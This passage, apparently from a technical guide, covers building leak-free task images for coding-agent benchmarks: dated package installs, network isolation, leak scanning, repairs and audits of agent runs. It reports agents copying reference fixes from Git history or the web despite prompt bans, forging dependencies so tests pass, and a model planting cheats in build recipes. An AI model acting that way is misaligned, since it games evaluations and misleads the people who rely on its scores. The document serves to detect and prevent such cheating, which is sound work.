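Zhang and colleagues built a similar proxy for SWE-bench-Live, which lets pip install only package versions released no later than the base commit. For each task, a language-model agent sets up the project inside a container and may search the web or the project's issue tracker for help. The pipeline then saves that container as the task's image, so anything the agent downloaded without going through the proxy could remain in it. A builder who copies this design should check the image for such downloads.

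### Date options in uv and pip

Python installers now have date limits of their own. uv, an installer from the company Astral, has the option `--exclude-newer`. In the typing_extensions tests, the developers pass it the date of the latest commit. That is a good idea for task images too, but their command prints the time in the committer's time zone and then labels it as UTC. If somebody in Tokyo made the commit, the limit would be nine hours too late. This version converts the time properly and reads it from the trusted clone, because a new single-commit repository may have a different date:

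```
CUTOFF=$(TZ=UTC git -C /trusted/tidetable show -s --format=%cd \
    --date=format-local:'%Y-%m-%dT%H:%M:%SZ' BASE)
uv pip install --exclude-newer "$CUTOFF" -r requirements.txt
```

According to Astral's *Resolution*, uv compares the date limit with the upload time of each file, not with the release date of the version. It does not replace installed packages unless the builder adds `--reinstall`. If no suitable version is left, the error message does not mention the date limit, so it can look as if the package never had a suitable release. uv also accepts the limit in `pyproject.toml`, but it is better to keep it out of that file, because the agent could read it there and the tree digest would no longer match.

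pip has had a similar option, `--uploaded-prior-to`, since version 26.0. ichard26 (2026), in *whats new in pip 26.0*, warns that the two tools treat a bare date differently. Given `2021-03-04`, pip stops at the beginning of that day and uv at the end of it, so they may install different versions. A full timestamp in UTC avoids the problem.

pip 26.0 does not run on Python 3.8 or older, which many old projects need. The builder can use uv instead, because it is a separate program that does not have to run on the project's Python. An old pip also works with a filtering index, since it only needs the address.

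pip's *User Guide* explains that its date limit does not apply to local files or to packages installed directly from a Git repository, and uv's limit does not apply to Git packages either. If a project requires the latest state of another project's main branch, the builder has to find the last commit before the cutoff and specify it by hand.

### npm and Linux packages

For JavaScript projects, npm's documentation describes a `before` setting that installs only versions available by a given time and stops with an error if there are none. A lock file from the base commit is better because npm uses its exact versions as long as they satisfy the project's requirements, and `npm ci` installs them without changing `package.json`.

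Since npm 12, Git dependencies are off by default, so the builder must allow them before some old projects will install. npm then uses the current default branch unless the requirement names a commit or version. According to owlstronaut in *fix min release age zero*, npm passes the `before` date to the separate npm process that prepares such a dependency. That limits the packages the dependency needs, but not the dependency's own code.

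For system packages, Debian keeps a dated archive that goes back to 2005. A builder could use this source line for *tidetable*:

```
deb [check-valid-until=no] https://snapshot.debian.org/archive/debian/20210304T000000Z/ buster main
```

Without the setting in brackets, the package manager rejects old package lists as expired. If the archive has no copy from the exact time, it supplies the most recent earlier one. A few copies are missing, including those from 4 to 8 September 2019.

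Ubuntu's snapshot service is less useful for old bugs because it covers only dates after 1 March 2023 and only Ubuntu 23.10 and later support it. According to its instructions, every command needs the `--snapshot` option. Omitting it from even one installation command in an image recipe is enough to bring in current packages.

### How a dated install fails

Some indexes don't provide upload dates to compare with the cutoff. The default HTML version of the Python index format leaves them out, and older records may lack them even in the newer JSON version, according to AWS's *package version age gating*. Company proxies can also omit them. Artifactory, for example, provides the dates only after an administrator turns on the JSON format (Choy, 2026, *How to Support Upload Date-Based Package Filtering for uv and pip*).

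uv treats a file without a date as unavailable, and pip stops with an error. Both behaviours are safe, if inconvenient. A homemade filter may instead let undated files through, and uv can be told to ignore the limit for a single package, which would allow today's release. It is safer to look up the right version and request it explicitly.

A second problem is that maintainers often upload a release's source first and the prebuilt wheels some hours later. If the cutoff falls in between, the installer finds only the source and has to build it, which may fail if the image has no compiler.

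*The Import Tax* (Pittala, 2026), a study of how long Python packages take to load, resolved each release's dependencies twice, once as of August 2026 and once as of the release's publication. It set the second cutoff at the end of the day after publication so that wheels uploaded late would count.

The extra day was harmless there because the study had no fix to hide. In a bug-fixing task, maintainers may merge and publish a fix within hours of the base commit, and an extra day could let in a package that mentions it. The extra day would be safe for *tidetable* because its fix came five days later. A narrower solution is to extend the limit only for the package with the late wheel, for example with `--exclude-newer-package gridlib=2021-03-05`, after checking that the source release predates the cutoff.

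When pip builds a package from source, it installs the build tools in a temporary environment, as pip's *Build System Interface* describes. Before pip 26.2, image builders could control the versions of those tools with an ordinary constraints file, set through the variable `PIP_CONSTRAINT`. They now need `--build-constraint` instead. An old, unchanged image recipe can therefore start using newer build tools after a pip upgrade.

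Some old packages also need a tool that they don't list as a dependency. In Pittala's study, older releases read their own version number through `pkg_resources`, a module in setuptools. Environments made by pip used to include setuptools, but those made by uv do not. Pittala repeated the failed installations with a setuptools release from before the date limit and below version 81, because version 82 removed the module.

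The interpreter can be too new as well. Wheels with compiled code usually fit only particular Python versions, so a compiled package from March 2021 often has no wheel for Python 3.12, and its source may not build there. A package written purely in Python may install but fail to run. In the macOS part of Pittala's measurements, 2,313 installations failed because the release did not support the Python version in use. Another 1,606 releases installed but failed when imported, most often because they needed an optional dependency or the module `distutils`, which Python 3.12 no longer includes. Using an older Python is a better remedy than moving the date limit forward until something installs, because moving the limit brings back the later material.

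Fujii and colleagues have a workable rule for choosing a Python version. A language model searches the project's configuration files or README for the supported versions, and the pipeline takes the newest matching version released before the commit. If the files do not specify any, it takes the newest minor version available a year before the commit, in its latest patch release as of the commit. For *tidetable* this gives Python 3.8.8. The year's delay gives package maintainers time to publish compatible wheels.

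Base images usually come with recent tools, and a date limit does not replace them. PyPI's *devpi-timemachine helps you manage your Python dependencies from a point in time* gives an example with the limit set to 1 January 2020. Pip installs requests 2.22.0, from 2019, but the environment still contains pip 23.1.2 and setuptools 67.7.2, both from 2023, and that version of pip bundles a newer copy of requests. The builder should start from an older base image or replace these tools explicitly.

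A filtered index can't offer releases that maintainers have since deleted from PyPI, so the installer picks an older version than the original developers had. The forum thread *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions* announces a collection of files deleted since September 2023, but a commenter warns that it probably contains a lot of malware. Installing the slightly older version is usually better, because it reveals nothing about the fix.

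### Closing the index during the run

None of this work keeps the fix from the agent if it can reach the ordinary package index during the task. The agent can run `pip download tidetable==2.3.1`, unpack the file and read the repaired `render()`. An agent working on pypdf, a Python library for PDF files, downloaded the fixed release after web access and the Git history had been closed off.

Neither changing pip's default index nor setting a date in an environment variable prevents this, since the agent can name another index on the command line. With pypi-timemachine, the agent may not need another server, because it can put a later date in the `/snapshot/` address. The builder therefore has to enforce the limit outside the container, by blocking every other host and allowing only one fixed date on the mirror.

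The alternative is to give the agent no network at all:

| | No network | Dated mirror |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can install | Only what the image contains | Anything published by the cutoff that still exists |
| What the builder has to prepare | All dependencies, build tools and test packages | The mirror, and a firewall that blocks everything else |
| What happens after a mistake | A package is missing, and an install or test may fail | The agent may be able to download the fix |

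A dated mirror is closer to the original developers' situation than having no network, and it lets the agent install a debugging tool or compare older releases of the project. But no network is the safer default for most bug-fixing tasks, because a mistake in the mirror's setup may go unnoticed, whereas a missing package often causes an obvious error. Some projects have tests that need a connection, and Fujii and colleagues excluded those by running the tests offline.

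As a middle course, the builder can download a set of packages through the filtering index, put them in a directory in the image, and let the agent install from there with pip's `--no-index` and `--find-links` options. pip's own date limit does not apply to local files, so the filtering has to happen during the download.

### Tasks that require later releases

In some tasks, the agent is supposed to use packages released after the base commit. In TimeMachine-bench, for example, the agent has to adapt old code to new dependencies, so reinstalling the old versions would defeat the purpose. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that a later commit in the project may have made the same change, but they argue that the later code will have changed so much that it offers only a similar solution. This argument is less convincing for small edits, and the median task in their human-verified set requires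 changing only two lines.

*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) presents 307 tasks from 43 projects in which the agent has to upgrade a dependency with a known security flaw. Package indexes stay open because the agent needs the repaired version of the dependency, but it should not find the project's own later upgrade, including any code changes that went with it.

The team therefore provides only the pinned commit, with no remote address, branches or tags. It blocks GitHub and several sites that copy files from it, although two projects are exempt from the full block because their setup needs GitHub. Only one of the three agents, Claude Code working without help from the security company Snyk, also has no access to Snyk's scanner or vulnerability database, which would give it the version to install. The rest of the web stays open, including changelogs and migration guides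 outside GitHub.

Pasiunaite and colleagues block sites through the container's hosts file, and they acknowledge that an agent can bypass this by using an IP address, an unlisted mirror or a web archive. They also note that about 25 of the projects are published libraries, so an agent could download a later release of the project and copy the upgrade from it, much as in the pypdf case. They did not keep Claude Code's transcripts, so nobody can check whether this happened.

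They expect any leakage to favour Claude Code, since Snyk's own agent has no web tool and its prompt forbids such downloads. Snyk's agent still came first, with 90.2% of upgrades passing, against 77.5% for Claude Code with Snyk's scan results and 59.6% without them. Web leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the ranking, though it could have raised Claude Code's scores. This reasoning doesn't extend to the package indexes, which Snyk's agent could also reach by running commands.

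The team plans to filter network traffic and keep transcripts in a future run. For the published libraries, a mirror could also limit the project's own package by date while leaving its dependencies unrestricted. The agent could then install every dependency upgrade it needs, but not a version of the package that already contains the finished task.

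## Testing the finished image and repairing what fails

A later build step can undo earlier cleaning, so the builder needs to test the whole image in the state the agent will receive. The test has four steps: search every file for text from the fix, list every copy of the project, run the bug's reproduction against each copy, and have a person or model look for hints that the search missed.

### Searching every file

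As in the earlier searches, the search terms are the names, messages and comments that the reference patch adds, but this search also includes the patch's longer new lines. The builder drops any term that already appears in the base commit and puts the rest in a file, one per line, with no blank lines because a blank line would make `grep` match every line.

Searching a copy outside the container avoids changing the image:

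```
mkdir /tmp/check
docker create --name check tidetable-task
docker export check | tar -x -C /tmp/check

# Text and compiled files
grep -raFl -f terms.txt /tmp/check

# Archives
find /tmp/check -type f \( -name '*.whl' -o -name '*.zip' \
    -o -name '*.jar' -o -name '*.egg' \) -exec sh -c \
    'unzip -p "$1" | grep -qaF -f terms.txt && echo "$1"' sh {} \;
find /tmp/check -type f \( -name '*.tar.gz' -o -name '*.tgz' \) \
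    -exec sh -c \
    'tar -xzOf "$1" | grep -qaF -f terms.txt && echo "$1"' sh {} \;

# Everything stored in Git
git -C /tmp/check/image/tidetable cat-file \
    --batch-all-objects --batch | grep -aF -f terms.txt
```

The last command reads Git's stored objects, including those that no branch or commit refers to any more. An ordinary text search misses their contents because Git compresses them. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, describe a benchmark of 280 chains of coding requests taken from project histories. They recreate Git's storage from scratch for each image because unreachable objects can remain after Git's own cleanup command.

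These commands recognise archives by file extension and search only one level deep, so a wheel inside a tar file has to be unpacked first. The exported copy also omits mounted volumes and environment variables, both of which an agent can read.

A text search of compiled files finds names and messages but not a change from `<` to `<=`. An agent can still use a compiled file that contains such a change. *Patch2Vuln* (2026) describes a system that decompiles the functions that differ between the old and new builds of a Linux package, then has a model reconstruct the security flaw without seeing the source patch. An image with both a broken and a repaired build gives an agent the same kind of material.

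### Running the reproduction against every copy

For each copy in the inventory described earlier, the builder records the path, the version and the reason it is there, then runs the example from the bug report against it. This finds repaired copies whatever their format or version number, including those whose code differs too much from the reference patch for a text search to match.

For *tidetable*, the reproduction can be three lines of Python, saved in an otherwise empty directory so that Python doesn't import something else by accident:

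```
import tidetable
print(tidetable.__file__)
print(tidetable.render(tidetable.Station("Empty", readings=[])))
```

In a throwaway container, the builder points Python at one copy at a time:

```
PYTHONPATH=/image/tidetable/.tox/py/lib/python3.8/site-packages \
    python /tmp/repro/repro.py
```

The printed path confirms which copy ran. The results might look like this (all invented):

| Copy | Version | Result | Conclusion |
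|---|---|---|---|
| Source tree | 2.3.1.dev14 | Crashes as reported | It has the bug, as it should. |
| `.tox/` environment | 2.3.1.dev17 | Prints the header row | It contains the fix. |
| Copy vendored by a chart tool | 2.2.4 | Prints the header row | It contains the backported fix, despite the lower number. |
| Wheel in the pip cache | 2.3.0 | Crashes as reported | It is harmless. |
| Old copy in `/opt` | 1.0 | Fails to import | The result is inconclusive, so the builder has to read the code. |

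A copy that doesn't show the bug probably contains the fix, but it could predate the bug. If the crash first appeared in *tidetable* 2.0, version 1.4 would work correctly, and the original developers could have consulted it. The bug may also depend on a particular version of Python or another library, so a working copy is evidence of a fix only if the source tree fails in the same setup.

A test can also fail for a reason unrelated to the bug. When Xiao and colleagues checked which commit had introduced a bug, they counted a run as showing the bug only if it produced the reported symptom. They also repeated each run and required the results to agree. Requiring the reported symptom would rule out the import failure in the table as evidence that the old copy has the bug.

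### Reading for hints that a search misses

Somebody also has to read the files, because a string search can miss a leak. For example, a comment in the compatibility code of *tidemap* 3.0 says that newer versions of *tidetable* return the header row by themselves, but it contains neither `header_only` nor any complete line from the fix. To get a manageable reading list, the builder can search for the project's name outside its own directory, then add any documentation that does not come from the base commit.

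A model can do much of this reading if it has the bug report and the reference patch. It should give the path and an exact quotation for every hint it reports, so that a script can confirm that the passage exists. Xiao and colleagues screened bug reports this way. A model proposed decisions and supported them with quotations, which the team checked against the originals. They also had people judge 80 cases for calibration. The final human review mentioned earlier removed 26 of 657 candidates, though not all for leaks.

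Another approach is to have an agent try to cheat. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) remove a working feature from a project and train agents to write it again. Before training, an agent searches everything the solver could see for a way to recover the feature, including caches, compiled files and installed copies. It logs the commands and output behind each suspected leak. A separate review compares this evidence with the reference solution, and the team rejects the task if the review confirms the leak. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a similar agent that screens environments over several rounds, with cleaning in between.

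The two methods find different things because a reader with the patch can recognise a paraphrase of the fix that a solver would miss, while an agent searching on its own may look somewhere that isn't on the reading list.

Simple oddities are also worth checking for. Cuadron and Gupta check versions, import paths and Git data automatically, then have agents work through a checklist for each image. The checklist includes whether `/tmp` is empty and whether the image's layers are a plausible size, since an unexpectedly large layer may contain a forgotten build.

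### Testing the scanner with planted leaks

When a scan finds nothing, the image may be clean or the scanner may have missed something. The builder can check the scanner by planting known leaks in copies of some images and counting how many the scan finds. The planted leaks should cover each kind of material and each grade of how much a leak reveals about the fix. Ideally, someone other than the scanner's author chooses them, since people tend to test for the cases they already had in mind.

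Cuadron and Gupta tested their grading system in much the same way. They submitted 20 planted attacks, including altered tests and forged Git references, which all scored 0, and five unusual but legitimate solutions, which all scored 1. Tests of a scanner also need harmless examples, such as the old *tidetable* roadmap entry, because otherwise a scanner that flagged every file would pass.

Another variant uses the planted leak to test the agent. Le and colleagues, who studied benchmarks for repairing security flaws, built their test system so that they could relax its isolation and study a leak as a controlled change.

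The following example is invented. A builder copies ten task images, plants four leaks in each, and runs the scan.

| Planted leak | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Line from the fix in a text file | 10 | 10 |
| Repaired copy in an ordinary directory | 10 | 9 |
| Repaired copy in an archive | 10 | 8 |
| Paraphrased description of the fix | 10 | 3 |
| **Total** | **40** | **30** |

Recall is the share of known leaks that the scan finds, here 30 / 40 = 75%. It is much higher for copied lines and repaired copies (27 of 30) than for paraphrases (3 of 10). Because the test includes only 10 planted paraphrases, their recall is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 60%.

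The scan raises 90 flags. Thirty point to leaks that the builder planted, and a reviewer confirms that six more point to real leaks already in the images. Precision, the share of flags that point to leaks, is therefore 36 / 90 = 40%. The planted leaks inflate this figure. Only six of the other 60 flags are correct, so the expected precision on ordinary images is 10%. Automatically deleting every flagged passage would remove 54 harmless ones.

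Recall also gives a rough estimate of how many leaks remain. If real leaks are as easy to find as the planted ones, finding six at 75% recall suggests that there were eight in total and two remain. If most real leaks are paraphrases, finding six suggests a total of about 20.

### How often engineers rejected leakage flags

In the review of SWE-Bench Pro, two automated audits flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and Dan and colleagues had engineers judge every flag. The engineers rejected claims of leakage more often than any other type. Those claims account for 26 of the 45 tasks that stayed unchanged because the flag did not hold. Leakage claims held at least partly in about 22 tasks, so their precision was roughly 46%. The team later discarded four of those 22 or so tasks.

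These flags concerned task instructions, which have to describe the behaviour that the hidden tests check, so some overlap with the reference patch is unavoidable. One audit treated long requirement sections as a warning sign because they often transcribed the patch. Repository files overlap with the patch for different reasons, since the old code and the fix use the same names and developers often copy an existing pattern. The 46% therefore doesn't carry over to a scan of files, but it is a good reason to review automated flags before acting on them.

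The engineers' method of recording decisions is easy to copy. For each claim, they noted whether it held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the file and line that settled it. High-priority flags received a second independent review and then a third by the project team. For leaks in files, the citation should also include the same passage from the base commit, or a note that the passage is absent there.

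### Choosing a repair

Once a person has confirmed a leak, the builder has five options:

| Repair | Realism | Risk of breaking the build | Visible gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from the correct state | Highest | High if old dependencies no longer install | None |
| Delete the file | Lower if the original developers had a version of it | Moderate, because build scripts and tests may read it | Links and file lists may still mention it |
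| Redact the passage | High if the builder restores the old wording | Low | A missing section or version may stand out |
| Drop the task | The remaining tasks stay as they were, but the set may become less varied | None | None |
| Keep the material and disclose it | Lower, because the agent has help the developers lacked | None | None |

Rebuilding the image is the best repair when the source tree came from the wrong commit or an installation had no date limit, since one such mistake often causes several leaks. But a rebuild can bring in new material, so the new image needs the whole acceptance test again. For the same reason, Cuadron and Gupta approve the digest of a particular image rather than the recipe for building it.

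**Deletion** suits caches, logs and unused copies. It is riskier for documentation, because many Python projects read their README or changelog during installation, which fails if the file is missing. If the base commit has an older version, restoring that version is better than deleting the file.

**Redaction** works best for a few lines in a file that otherwise belongs in the image. Xiao and colleagues delete revealing parts of bug reports and never paraphrase them, so the agent reads only the developer's own wording. They dropped one case, from the Python interpreter, because deleting the revealing parts left no intelligible description of the bug. Redacting a changelog can also leave a noticeable gap. If *tidetable* 2.3.0 and 2.4.0 have sections and 2.3.1 has none, an agent may guess what the missing section contained.

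The builder must make these edits before creating the snapshot's single commit. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning, describes SWE-smith tasks in which the bug was an uncommitted change. An agent could display the bug with `git diff` and undo it with `git checkout`. If the redactions were also uncommitted, an agent could restore the deleted text with one command.

**Dropping the task** is the safest choice when the tests need the leaking file. Wang and colleagues exclude such tasks, and Cuadron and Gupta drop any frozen task that fails a check instead of repairing it. The main drawback is reduced variety. Projects with thorough documentation and many companion packages are likely to fail more often, so a strict filter could leave a set of poorly documented ones.

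**Keeping the material** is reasonable if it gives only a weak hint or the task requires it, as with the changelogs and migration guides that Pasiunaite and colleagues leave available to their agents. An evaluator can disclose a leak and report the score with and without the affected tasks. Disclosure is much less useful in training, because the model learns from the leak whether or not the builder documents it.

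Any repair has to change what the agent receives. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose configuration listed the commit with the fix in a field that the test system never used. Editing that field would have changed nothing, because the agent was reading the fix from the Git history in the image.

### Checking the repaired image

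The first check is whether the leak is closed. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, a repair removed the fix from the Git history, and the command that had displayed it no longer worked. But the image still contained a readable copy of a hidden test, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After the team removed that copy, further attempts with two models did not reach the test. *Avalon-M1* reports more generally that closing one route often led agents to another.

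A few clean attempts are weak evidence that the image has no leaks, however. If an agent finds a leak in one attempt out of seven, eight attempts will all miss it about 29% of the time. It takes 20 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Repeating the file search takes less effort, and fresh attempts are most useful for routes the search does not cover.

The builder then has to confirm that the task still works:

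1. **The reference patch passes.** If it fails, the repair probably removed something that the build or the tests needed.
2. **The empty patch fails.** If it passes, the tests may be running a repaired copy or no longer exercising the bug.
3. **The other tests still run.** The builder should compare the names and results of all tests before and after the repair, because a missing file can make a test skip without an error. One SWE-Bench Pro test was skipped because the image lacked a security program, and the verifier counted the skip as a failure whatever the agent had done.

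Every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2 meets the first two conditions. Ye and colleagues repeat these two checks across six fresh containers to catch unstable tests. The two runs without the solution must fail, and the four runs with it must pass. Xiao and colleagues also test the scoring program, which must give full credit to the stored answer and none to wrong or malformed ones.

The repaired task should also still be solvable honestly. After Luo and colleagues blocked internet access in a robot-modelling task, only one of the three models they tried solved it, in one of its three attempts. If nobody solves a repaired task legitimately, Luo and colleagues consider the leak closed but the task not yet ready for use.

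Checks that run inside the image can be compromised. Of Cuadron and Gupta's 397 environments, 225 initially passed a replay of the reference patches. They let the model GPT-5.6-sol edit the build recipes of the rest, and 167 more passed. A later audit found cheats in some of the repaired images. In some, code in the test framework turned passing results into failures, so the bug appeared to be present. In others, a wrapper around Git's patch command gave the reference patch special treatment. The team dropped all 32 environments the audit flagged and moved grading to a separate container.

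An image that passes every check can still give wrong grades if old compiled files build up during an agent's run. Python saves compiled bytecode in `.pyc` files and normally reuses it if the source file's size and modification time match the recorded values. Dan and colleagues found runs in which an agent had used `git stash` to set its changes aside, look at the original code and then restore the changes. The repaired source then had the same size and timestamp as the buggy version Python had compiled, so the verifier imported the buggy code.

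Python can run stale bytecode and make a correct repair fail if the fix replaces one character with another and the agent switches between versions within a second. The acceptance checks are unlikely to reveal the problem, because they usually run in fresh containers where nobody has switched versions. The verifier for SWE-Bench Pro V2 now deletes all `.pyc` files and `__pycache__` directories before it runs the hidden tests, and the team also grades each patch in a clean copy of the image.

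## What agents' runs show about use of later material

Inspecting an image shows what an agent could find in it. To learn whether agents find later material and benefit from it, evaluators read run logs or compare results with and without the material. They have done this mainly for Git history and the web, and less often for copies on disk. There is almost no direct evidence about changelogs, documentation and comments.

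### How an audit works

The log of a run contains every command the agent ran, the output it received, and the text the model wrote. Because logs are long, auditors usually work in two stages. A script scans all the runs for commands that might have revealed the fix, and then a person or model reads the flagged runs.

Wang and colleagues audited 5,174 runs on SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents rewrite a feature that its builders removed from a project. The runs covered 26 combinations of agent program and model. The agents had access to the project's history and an open network, but their prompt forbade them to retrieve the original code.

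A run counted as retrieval if the agent viewed the original implementation, or content directly derived from it, by any route. Reading the current source tree or the functional tests did not count, nor did installing the project's declared dependencies.

The script flagged any command that read an older or newer revision, downloaded something from a code host, installed a package at a fixed version, or read a file in a directory of installed or vendored packages. These rules were deliberately broad and flagged about a quarter of the runs. A language model then read each flagged run, determined whether the agent had obtained the implementation, and cited the steps that showed it. It also classified the route as Git history, a local copy, the internet or a package manager. If an agent downloaded a file and then copied it, only the download counted as the route.

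A script flagged runs for possible retrieval, and a reader checked the flagged runs and confirmed roughly two thirds of them. The confirmed rate was 16% of runs, and up to 40% for one model, with most retrieval through Git history. Runs that the script missed are harder to count because the reader never sees them. Giving the reader a random sample of unflagged runs would help estimate how many were missed. If it reads 300 and finds no retrieval, the rate among unflagged runs is probably below 1%.

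This audit is limited evidence about bug fixing for two reasons. First, the removed feature existed before the task's starting point, so an agent could often find it in old commits, whereas a bug fix is normally only in commits made after that point. Second, the script ignored commands that listed only commit hashes and titles, on the grounds that they reveal nothing until the agent opens a commit. In a bug-fixing task, however, an agent can learn the fixed behaviour from a title alone, such as "Print header row for stations with no readings".

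### What other audits counted

CAISI found much less retrieval when five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. The agents had internet access so that they could install dependencies. A model searched the logs and people checked the cases it found, but CAISI warns that the search tool may have missed some. Only o3 solved tasks by reading newer code, in two of the 498. Opus 4 opened some future commits, but never the one with the fix.

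Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, had a model audit 731 runs of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing model received the task description and the full log but not whether the run had passed, so the outcome could not influence its judgement. The agent found the merged pull request or the repaired file on the web in 57% of the runs, and took the fix from Git history in 9%. It retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

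Differences between the models probably explain much of the gap between 0.4% and 63%. CAISI tested older models, and Jain found that blocking access to the fix generally lowered newer models' scores more. Prompts also matter, since Jain saw more attempts to find the fix when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

Compagna counted 182 confirmed cases of cheating on SusVibes across many combinations of agent program and model. Of these, 137 involved recall from training and six involved fixed copies in the workspace, including the Mako case. The other 39 apparently involved Git history or the web. The prompt had banned both, which may have lowered their share. These counts cover only known cases and don't measure how often agents cheat.

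In a later test on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5. The model contacted code hosts in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of those 32. Contacting a host is weaker evidence of leakage than obtaining the fix. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), a report on training an AI agent, does not count network commands alone as leakage, since an agent may only be installing a dependency or checking its connection.

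The closest evidence on leftover text is an audit in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models. The team ran its largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and had another model judge the 500 runs that passed. The judge flagged 24, and in eight of those the agent had read the expected answer in plain text in the task's setup or generator scripts. So agents read and use text that task builders leave behind. But a setup script with the exact answer helps an agent much more than a release note would, and most of these tasks are not historical bug fixes.

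### Scores with a route open and closed

An audit can count lookups, but it can't show how many of those tasks the agent would have solved anyway. In Jain's tests, Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of tasks. If 63% of those successes involved retrieval, the agent retrieved the fix and passed in about 55% of all tasks. Yet the score fell by only 14.1 points, to 73.0%, when Jain removed the Git history and restricted the network, so the agent would apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

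Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Because Jain closed both routes together, the scores don't show how much each contributed. Package indexes stayed available, so an agent might still have downloaded a repaired release, as in the pypdf case.

Dan and colleagues report a result for GitHub alone. A frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from the site in 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The drop of 114 may overstate the effect of the leak, because the comparison started only with successes, so the count could only fall. Some of the 114 might also have failed in a second attempt with GitHub open.

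Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 models on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro without internet access, once with the public images and once with future commits removed. The source tree was the same in both. With those commits removed, three models scored several points lower: Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, Sonnet 4.6 from 53.67% to 50.01%, and GPT-5.4 from 59.90% to 56.58%. The other ten models' scores changed by about one point or less.

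They also counted successful runs in which the agent displayed the exact commit with the fix. For Opus 4.6, this happened in 4.67% of tasks, less than its 6.87-point loss. The count is a lower bound because it leaves out other commands that reveal the same change, neighbouring commits and revealing commit messages. For GPT-5.4, the share was 5.33%, more than its 3.32-point loss, presumably because it could have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

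*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes a similar comparison on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual. Removing future commits did not raise the score of any of the eight models. Opus 4.7 lost the most, 8.0 points, and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0.

For Opus 4.6, Jain found a gap of less than one point on SWE-Bench Pro after blocking access to both Git history and the web, while Gupta and colleagues found a gap of almost seven points after removing only future commits. The prompts may partly explain the difference, because Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models a target such as at least 50 tool calls, which could encourage an agent to look through the history.

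In another trial, they told the model Qwen3.6 27B to examine a file's history before every edit. Its score on the leaking images was 66.81%. Under the ordinary prompt, it had scored 51.40% on those images and 49.68% on cleaned ones. Some of the gain could come from legitimate use of older commits, but the leak had made little difference until the prompt directed the model to it. The same could happen with documents if a prompt asks the agent to update the changelog, which is the file most likely to mention the fix.

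### Paired runs on leaking and cleaned images

A builder can measure a leak by running the same agent on two versions of each task. The images should be identical except for the material in question, with the same prompt, time limit and network access. For each task, the builder records whether the agent passed on both images, on one or on neither. In this invented example, an agent attempts 200 tasks once on each image:

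| | Passes on the cleaned image | Fails on the cleaned image |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the leaking image** | 96 | 22 |
| **Fails on the leaking image** | 8 | 74 |

The agent passes 118 tasks (59%) on the leaking images and 104 (52%) on the cleaned ones, a difference of seven points. Only the 30 tasks whose result changed help to test whether this difference is due to chance. Of these, 22 passed only on the leaking images and 8 only on the cleaned ones. If cleaning had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 1.6% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 12 points.

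Of the 118 tasks solved on the leaking images, 22 failed after cleaning. Eight other tasks went from failure to success, which indicates how much results vary by chance. Chance probably explains about eight of the 22 failures too, so the leak's net effect is closer to 14 tasks. The comparison of 351 copied solutions has no count of tasks that went from failure to success.

Many results can change by chance. Dan and colleagues compared two agent programs running the same model, GLM-5.3, on 642 tasks. Fifteen tasks passed only with the first program and 21 only with the second, a difference well within chance. Running each task several times gives a more precise estimate, and running the leaking image twice shows how often results change by chance.

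Grading also needs a clean container. Dan and colleagues found that when agents couldn't download a dependency, they sometimes forged one outside their patch, and the forgeries passed when the tests ran in the agent's own container. Such passes would raise scores on the cleaned images and make the leak's effect look smaller than it is.

### The missing evidence on documents

| Study | Method | Route it covers |
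|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Audit | Four routes, counted separately |
| CAISI | Audit | Newer code from GitHub or a package index |
| Compagna | Audit | Workspace copies and training recall, counted separately |
| *K2-Horizon* | Audit | Several, including answers in setup scripts |
| Jain | Audit and scores | Git history and web, closed together |
| Dan and colleagues | Repeat of solved tasks | GitHub |
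| Gupta and colleagues | Paired scores | Git history |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Paired scores | Git history |

No published study appears to isolate the effect of changelogs, documentation or comments. The comparisons that removed future commits did not change the source tree, so any revealing text in it was present both with and without those commits. Experiments that put later text in the task description show that such text can help agents, but not whether agents find it among a project's files. The comparison of historical bugs with the same bugs reintroduced into modern code changed the code as well as the text.

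The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. It would compare agents' runs on two images of each task, both with a single-commit history, no network and no repaired copies. One image would contain the later changelog entry, documentation sentence or comment, and the other would keep the wording from the base commit. Tasks whose hidden tests require behaviour that the issue does not state would be worth reporting separately, because later text is likely to help most there and an average over all tasks could hide a large effect on a few.

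### Why reading leaves weaker traces

Copied code is fairly easy to recognise. In the bluemonday case, Le and colleagues could compare the agent's edits with the earlier fix, and the agent referred to "the fix pattern used before" in its final message. Jain quotes a run in which Composer 2.5 applied the fix with `git cherry-pick`, a command that copies a commit's changes.

An agent that reads a document usually takes only a fact from it. Suppose an agent working on the partly reversed *tidetable* snapshot searches the project for "readings" and gets dozens of results, including this sentence from `docs/stations.md`: "A station with no readings produces a header row and no other rows." The agent then writes its own code to print the header row. Its patch may share no lines with the reference patch, and another agent could have written the same code by guessing correctly.

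The search looks harmless too. Wang and colleagues' script would not flag it, and their definition excludes reading the current tree. That exclusion is reasonable when the tree contains nothing later than the cutoff, but it means the audit would not count reading a leftover changelog or comment.

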